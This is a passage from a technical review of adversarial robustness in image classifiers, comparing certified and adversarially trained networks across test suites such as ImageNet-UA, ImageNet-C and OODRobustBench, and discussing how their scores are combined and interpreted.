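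So far, the verified program handles only fully connected networks without bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its sums. This limits it on harder images. On CIFAR-10, its network reached a verified accuracy of 35.95% at radius 0.14 after 19 hours of computing, while the best result from an unverified certifier was 78.1%. The proof also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but a network in use rounds its results.

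### Results for adversarially trained networks

Only two of these teams tested adversarially trained networks. Leino and colleagues did not, but their method would probably give such networks few certificates, because PGD training doesn't limit how steeply the scores change far from the training images.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen included one small MNIST network trained with PGD. The table gives VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds on the lowest safe confidence, as a percentage of the highest confidence each network can reach on any input. The third column gives the highest confidence on any image in the dataset, on the same scale.

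| Network | Training | Highest in dataset | L∞ 0.05 | L∞ 0.1 | Brightness up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons | Ordinary | 29% | – | – | 28% |
| 100 neurons | PGD | 73% | 57–58% | 80–81% | 37–38% |
| 550 neurons | Ordinary | 30% | 23–44% | 49–59% | 29–31% |
| 2,077 neurons | Ordinary | 42% | 25% | – | 21–23% |

At L∞ 0.1, a guarantee requires more confidence than the PGD-trained network has on any MNIST digit, so it typically covers no real digits. At 0.05, it covers only the digits the network classifies most confidently. Relative to the confidence on dataset images, the largest ordinary network does somewhat better than the PGD-trained one at 0.05 and about equally well on brightness. The networks differ in design as well as training, so the table can't show what PGD training contributed.

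Blohm and colleagues trained the same designs with and without adversarial training, using TRADES as the adversarial method. Measuring distances with PGD took about 30 times as long for the adversarially trained version of one CIFAR-10 design and eight times as long for another. The procedure takes small steps until the label changes, so the longer times suggest that errors were further away. But the certificates were less reliable for these networks. Only adversarially trained networks exceeded the guaranteed 1% limit on the share of confident test images closer to an error than the certificate allowed, reaching 1.65% on MNIST and 1.7% on CIFAR-10 in the worst runs.

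## Test suites of other attacks, corruptions and new images

A test suite applies many kinds of change to labelled images and gives a classifier a separate accuracy score for each kind. The original labels remain correct as long as the changes don't alter what the images show. A test suite proves nothing about a whole region of inputs, but it works on networks of any size and can include changes that no verifier handles, such as fog or a new camera angle.

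Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a fair comparison uses networks with similar clean accuracy or measures the share of correctly classified images that remain correctly classified after the change.

### Attacks in other norms

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested whether the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at L∞ radius 0.3, also resists changes measured in other norms. They ran several attacks for each norm and kept the most damaging result for each image. They compared the network with an ordinary one that has almost the same accuracy on clean images.

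| Permitted change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| L∞ up to 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| L2 up to 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| L0 up to 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

Adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. Even random black and white specks caused an error after a median of 13.5 pixels, compared with 44 for the ordinary network. Schott and colleagues also describe the network as no better than an undefended one against L2 attacks. The median change needed is similar (1.4 and 1.1), but its accuracy under attack is clearly better (35% compared with 8%), so some of the robustness carried over.

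The L2 result depended heavily on the choice of attack. The trained network kept 88% accuracy under L2 PGD but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the difference to the first layer of a network trained the same way. That layer ignores any pixel darker than about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L∞ attack within 0.3 can't raise them above this threshold. An L2 attack can raise a few pixels above it, but the gradient is zero below the threshold and so doesn't indicate which pixels PGD should change.

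On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh compared L∞ attacks with L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes in all pixels. They tested 1,000 images and let the attacker use whichever norm worked on each image. A network trained at L∞ radius 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks alone, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose. A network trained against L1 attacks had 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 53.1% when the attacker could choose. Training against both attacks raised the latter figure to 61.1%. A network without adversarial training scored zero in both tests.

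MNIST was harder, and networks trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together classified only about half of the digits correctly when the attacker could choose among the three. They had learned the same threshold trick, which made them look robust to gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks.

### Why one kind of robustness can cost another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, no classifier can be robust to both L∞ and L1 perturbations. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and d weak features. Each weak feature is random noise with variance 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by η, towards the correct label.

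Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.02. The sum of the weak features averages +200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A classifier can rely on either source of information:

- If it uses the strong feature, small L∞ changes can't fool it. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can spend all of it on that feature and turn +1 into −1.
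- If it uses the sum, the same L1 attacker can move the sum by only 2 out of 200. An L∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the sum by 400 and makes one class look like the other.

Mixing the two sources doesn't help. The theorem shows that every classifier's average error rate under the two attacks is at least 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer already achieves. Tramèr and Boneh derive a similar limit for L∞ changes and rotations. They point out that real images are far more complicated than this model, so the theorem doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. Their CIFAR-10 network trained against both norms scored about five points below the best result one could hope for, a much milder conflict than in the model.

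### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so the evaluator can try a grid of 31 angles and 25 combinations of shifts, or 775 versions of each image.

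| Network | Clean | One random change | PGD on the three numbers | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L∞ training | 98.65% | 88.02% | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 80.21% | 58.33% | 33.24% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, L∞ training made the network much more vulnerable, mainly to shifts. With shifts alone, the ordinary network kept 89.80% accuracy, while the L∞-trained network kept 34.13%. The two were about equally accurate with rotations alone.

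On CIFAR-10, L∞ training did no such harm and gave little benefit once clean accuracy is taken into account. Under the worst shift, the L∞-trained network still recognised 74% of the images it normally gets right, compared with 71% for the ordinary network. Under the worst rotation, both networks recognised about 26%.

PGD is badly misleading here. Under PGD, the adversarially trained MNIST network appears slightly more robust than the ordinary one, but its true accuracy on the grid is close to zero. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images against angle and shift and found many low peaks and large flat areas, where a search that follows the gradient gets stuck. Trying ten random rotations and shifts of each image was a stronger attack than 200 steps of PGD on every network they tested.

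### Attacks that the defender has not seen

A defender who knows that the test will include rotations can train on rotated images. ImageNet-UA, where UA stands for "unforeseen adversaries", therefore keeps its attacks out of training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced it with six attacks, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded it to 19 in a 2023 version of the same paper. Eight of these form the core of the test:

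| Attack | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| JPEG | Alters the numbers that the JPEG format stores in place of pixels |
| Elastic | Warps the image smoothly |
| Wood | Overlays rings like those in a piece of wood |
| Glitch | Greys the image, cuts it into bands and shifts their colours |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons |
| Pixel | Makes parts of the image blocky |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes |
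| Gabor | Covers the image with striped noise |

Each attack changes the image using a formula with adjustable numbers, such as the brightness of each snowflake. PGD uses gradients to search for the most damaging values within a limit. In one comparison, average accuracy was 74.1% under 1,000 random tries per image but 7.2% under PGD.

The main score is the unweighted average of accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. To test whether the altered images still showed the same things, four people labelled each image or marked it as too corrupted, and the majority decided. The majority was right on 95.4% of the unaltered images and about 91% of the altered ones, except for Glitch, where it was right on 80.2%. Some of the networks' errors on Glitch may therefore not be real errors.

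The table gives the average and three of the eight individual scores:

| Network | Clean | PGD, L∞ 4/255 | Average of eight | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 2.5% | 30.2% |
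| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% |

Adversarial training helps against attacks not used in training. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt averages 22.3% accuracy against them, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size, although the ordinary network's clean accuracy is nearly eight points higher. Adversarially trained networks do well against JPEG and Snow but poorly against Kaleidoscope, where large ordinary networks do better.

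DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the highest average. Kaufmann and colleagues take this as evidence that resistance to norm-bounded attacks isn't necessary for resistance to unforeseen ones. But when they ran the two improved forms of PGD from AutoAttack on DINOv2, its accuracy at L∞ 4/255 fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. All the ImageNet-UA attacks rely on ordinary PGD, so a stronger search might also lower DINOv2's average and eliminate its two-point lead over the adversarially trained ViT.

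The norm used in training also matters. Among ResNet-50 networks with similar clean accuracy, one trained at L∞ 4/255 (63.9% clean) averaged 7.9%, and one trained at an L2 radius of 3 (62.8% clean) averaged 12.2%. Kang and colleagues had found the same pattern on a 100-class version of ImageNet. They also showed that a network can specialise too far in L∞. Raising the training radius from 4/255 to 32/255 improved its L∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered its score on the six unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Lower clean accuracy can't explain this drop, because an L2-trained network with even lower clean accuracy scored 50.5 on the unseen attacks.

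More data and more varied training raised the scores. On a CIFAR-10 version of the suite, an ordinary network averaged 7.4% and an L∞-trained one 39.8%. A network trained on noise in several norms at once reached 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues reached 51.5% with L∞ training at 4/255 on 50 million generated images, and that network had 92.4% clean accuracy.

### Noise, blur and fog

ImageNet-C, a 2019 collection by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, tests classifiers on image corruptions that were not chosen to fool them. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, three are weather effects, and five are digital changes such as lower contrast and JPEG compression. To put easy and hard corruptions on one scale, the main score is a network's error on each corruption divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012,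 averaged over all the corruptions. Lower scores are better, and 100 means as many errors as AlexNet.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared this score with their own attacks, which they ran both with random values and with the usual search:

| ResNet-50 training | Clean | ImageNet-C score | Accuracy, random values | Accuracy, worst values found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
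| L2 | 56.1% | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞ | 54.5% | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The ordinary network is more accurate than the adversarially trained ones when the change is random, but less accurate when somebody searches for the most harmful version of the change. Its lead on random changes comes from its higher clean accuracy. Dividing the fourth column by clean accuracy gives 73% for the ordinary network, 77% for the L2-trained one and 74% for the L∞-trained one. The ordinary network still makes fewer errors overall on random changes, so a user who expects bad weather and no attackers would choose it.

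The average over 15 corruptions also hides opposite effects on different corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial training improves robustness to all the noise corruptions and to many kinds of blur, but reduces it for fog and contrast. Training on images with random noise has the same effects.

The explanation is based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe large areas of light and dark and high frequencies describe edges and texture. An ordinary network is sensitive to disturbances at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail and more dependent on the broad pattern. This helps with noise, which lies largely in the fine detail, but hurts with fog and low contrast, which alter the broad pattern. *Fourier Sensitivity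 and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) states more generally that networks biased towards low frequencies do better under high-frequency noise, and vice versa.

Averaging over the five strengths can hide differences between networks, just as averaging over the 15 corruptions can. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) points out that the original ImageNet-C study didn't analyse each strength separately. A network that handles light fog perfectly and fails completely in heavy fog can have the same average as one that makes some errors in both.

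### Attacks on corrupted and newly collected images

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran norm-bounded attacks on images that already differed from the training data, such as foggy ones. Such images are called "out of distribution" (OOD). For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used the 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, and four datasets of other images from the same classes. The four for ImageNet include a newly collected test set, a set of drawings and other artworks, and photographs of household objects from unusual angles. In a separate test, they ran six attacks that the classifiers had not been trained against on the original test images. Two use a larger radius or a different norm, two limit how different the image may look to people, as estimated by a network, one warps the image and one changes its colours.

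Testing one network on all the altered datasets takes 79 rounds of attacks for each training set-up, so Li and colleagues used a faster substitute for AutoAttack that gives similar results. They tested 706 networks, 187 of them from other teams. Some of the CIFAR-10 results are:

| Network | Clean, original images | Clean, altered datasets | Attacked, original images | Attacked, altered datasets | Six unfamiliar attacks |
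|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, WRN-70-16 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| AS, two networks combined | 95.2% | 79.0% | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| HAT, WRN-28-10 | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| HE, WRN-34-20 | 85.1% | 66.9% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| FBF, PreActResNet-18 | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

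Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 18 points lower on the altered datasets. It fell by 30 points under fog and 32 under low contrast, which agrees with the frequency explanation. Some networks also had individual weaknesses. HAT, for example, lost 46 points under one kind of noise, compared with an average loss of nine.

Li and colleagues conclude that more robust networks lose more under such changes, and that progress on the original test set therefore brings diminishing returns. The more robust network does lose more in points. Averaged over the two right-hand columns, BDM loses about 31 points of robust accuracy and FBF about 18. But as a share of their original robust accuracy, the losses are almost identical, at 43% and 42%.

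Without an attack, the robust networks' accuracy on altered datasets is about what their clean accuracy would suggest. AS drops from 95.2% to 79.0%, and PLAT, which was trained specifically to handle corruptions, drops from 94.7% to 80.3%. But PLAT has no resistance to attacks on either original or altered images. CARD-Deck, then the leader of RobustBench's separate ranking for corruptions, has 83.5% accuracy on the altered datasets but only 0.5% when those images are attacked.

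### How far robust accuracy predicts the rest

A test suite would be unnecessary if robust accuracy on the original test set predicted all the other scores. Li and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line for each kind of change and using R² to measure how well it described the networks.

R² was above 0.9 for most altered datasets. The fit was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and two of the newly collected datasets. Excluding the less accurate and less robust networks weakened the fit further. The prediction is therefore least reliable for choosing among the best networks, where it is most needed.

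Robust accuracy also predicted resistance to attacks with other radii and norms, with an R² above 0.7 throughout. This is compatible with the poor transfer between norms on MNIST, because L2 robustness can be much lower than L∞ robustness in every network and still be higher in networks with higher L∞ robustness. Among L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, however, R² was close to zero for the warping attack and for one of the two attacks that limit visible difference. Robust accuracy still predicted resistance to colour changes well.

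Extending each line to a robust accuracy of 100% gives a rough ceiling for present methods. For L∞-trained networks, the ceiling is 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet when the attacked datasets are altered, and 52% on both under the six unfamiliar attacks. These are long extrapolations, since no L∞-trained network in the study had a robust accuracy much above 70%. They may also be too high, because even people would probably score only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, networks with ten points more robust accuracy on clear images had only one point more on foggy ones.

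The study predates today's CIFAR-10 leader, whose robust accuracy of 73.71% is three points above BDM's. The leader would score about two points higher than BDM on the altered datasets if the relationship between the two accuracies is the same as it is between TRADES and BDM in the table.

### Generated images with one factor changed

New photographs usually differ from old ones in several ways at once. A collection of bears from another country may have different backgrounds, camera angles and light, so a lower score can't be traced to any one of them. An image generator can change one factor at a time. The evaluator keeps the latent code and the class fixed, adds snow or turns the animal around, and compares the classifier's predictions on the two versions. CNS-Bench, which includes generated snow, is one such suite.

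Comparing pairs removes part of the labelling problem. If the generator drew a wolf where it should have drawn a dog, the error is probably in both versions and cancels out of the difference. But the difference still includes any errors that the change introduces. If people reject 4% of the pictures without snow and 10% of those with it, and a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, up to six of those ten points could come from pictures in which the snow has hidden the animal. People therefore have to check samples at every strength of the effect, because labels that are right in mild snow may be wrong in a blizzard.

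The method also works only if the generator changes nothing else. A request for a dog on a beach may change the breed as well as the background. For adversarially trained networks, the clearest result so far is still the harm that Dunn and colleagues found under coarse changes.

### Combining the scores

Profiles of eight or 79 scores are hard to compare, so most suites also include a single summary score. Tramèr and Boneh define both an average error rate, which weights every attack equally, and a worst-case error rate. The worst case assumes that an attacker picks the most effective attack for each image, so an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack.

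The two can give opposite impressions. The table covers L∞ attacks combined with rotations and shifts:

| Dataset | Attack in training | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 45.8% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | Rotations and shifts | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Both | 87.6% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotations and shifts | 41.3% | 0.0% |
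| CIFAR-10 | Both | 72.4% | 65.7% |

An average of 47.3% suggests a network that is half robust. In fact, an attacker who knows both tricks always wins.

If a suite publishes only the score for each attack, the lowest score is the best available substitute for accuracy when the attacker can choose the attack for each image. It can't be lower than that accuracy, but it can be higher because different images may fail under different attacks. The MNIST network trained on both attacks scored 89.6% and 85.6% on them separately and 83.8% when the attacker could choose.

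If only the lowest score is reported, a single attack that is too strong or that spoils the images determines the whole result. On ImageNet-UA, the minimum is 0.0% for ConvNeXt-V2-large and 0.7% for the L∞-trained ResNet-50, even though ConvNeXt-V2-large does better on six of the eight attacks. The average and the minimum together are much more informative than either alone.

An average also depends on what the suite contains and how much each part counts. OODRobustBench averages the results on all corruptions, separately averages those on the four other datasets, and then takes the mean of the two. Each dataset therefore counts almost four times as much as each corruption. The overall score gives the six unfamiliar attacks as much weight as the corruptions and other datasets combined. This helps HE, which ranks 70th by robust accuracy but third overall because of its 46.2% on the unfamiliar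 attacks. On the corruptions and other datasets alone, it would be 17th of the 20 networks in the published table.

The choice of attack strengths also affects the average. To make attacks comparable, Kang and colleagues tested each one at six strengths and divided a network's total accuracy by the total for networks trained against that attack. A score of 50 means that the network is half as accurate as networks trained against the attack. The wide range of strengths matters because a network trained against L2 attacks appeared to resist warping at low strength but did not resist stronger warping.

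### Can a network train for the suite?

Defenders can train for any fixed list of tests, as Engstrom and colleagues did for rotations and shifts. During training, they tried ten random versions of each image and taught the network the one with the highest loss. Accuracy on the worst of the 775 versions rose from 2.80% to 69.17% on CIFAR-10, with hardly any loss of clean accuracy. A similar network reached 82% when its predictions were also decided by a vote over several random versions of each image. These gains against rotation are real, but after such training the rotation score is no longer evidence of robustness to anything else.

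Test suites usually require defenders to keep the test attacks out of training. Under ImageNet-UA's rules, defenders may not use the eight core attacks but may use the other eleven to adjust their methods. The attacks are public, so the rule depends on researchers' honesty, and even honest researchers will tend to pursue the methods that score well.

Attacks classed as unfamiliar can also resemble those a network was trained on. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a network against changes that are visually small, as measured by another network. On OODRobustBench's six unfamiliar attacks, a PAT network scored 43.3%, compared with 27.9% for one trained with PGD, but two of the six limit visible difference much as PAT does. On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, whose attacks are less like PAT's training, PAT averaged 26.2% and the L2-trained network 25.0%. The datasets and networks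 differ, but the much smaller lead suggests that part of PAT's advantage on OODRobustBench came from the similarity between its training and the test attacks.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives the same danger as its reason for accepting adaptive attacks from outsiders. A suite could likewise add new attacks regularly, but older scores would then no longer be comparable with newer ones.

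A finite list of attacks also leaves out combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker divide a budget between two attacks, for example by rotating an image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and then adding L∞ noise at half the usual radius. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% for the MNIST network trained on both attacks, and from 65.7% to 56.0% for the CIFAR-10 network. Combining L∞ and L1 noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. They proved that for a linear classifier, mixing attacks from two norms is no stronger than using the better one alone, and networks are close to linear near an image. This result doesn't hold for rotation, because rotation moves pixels instead of adding to them.
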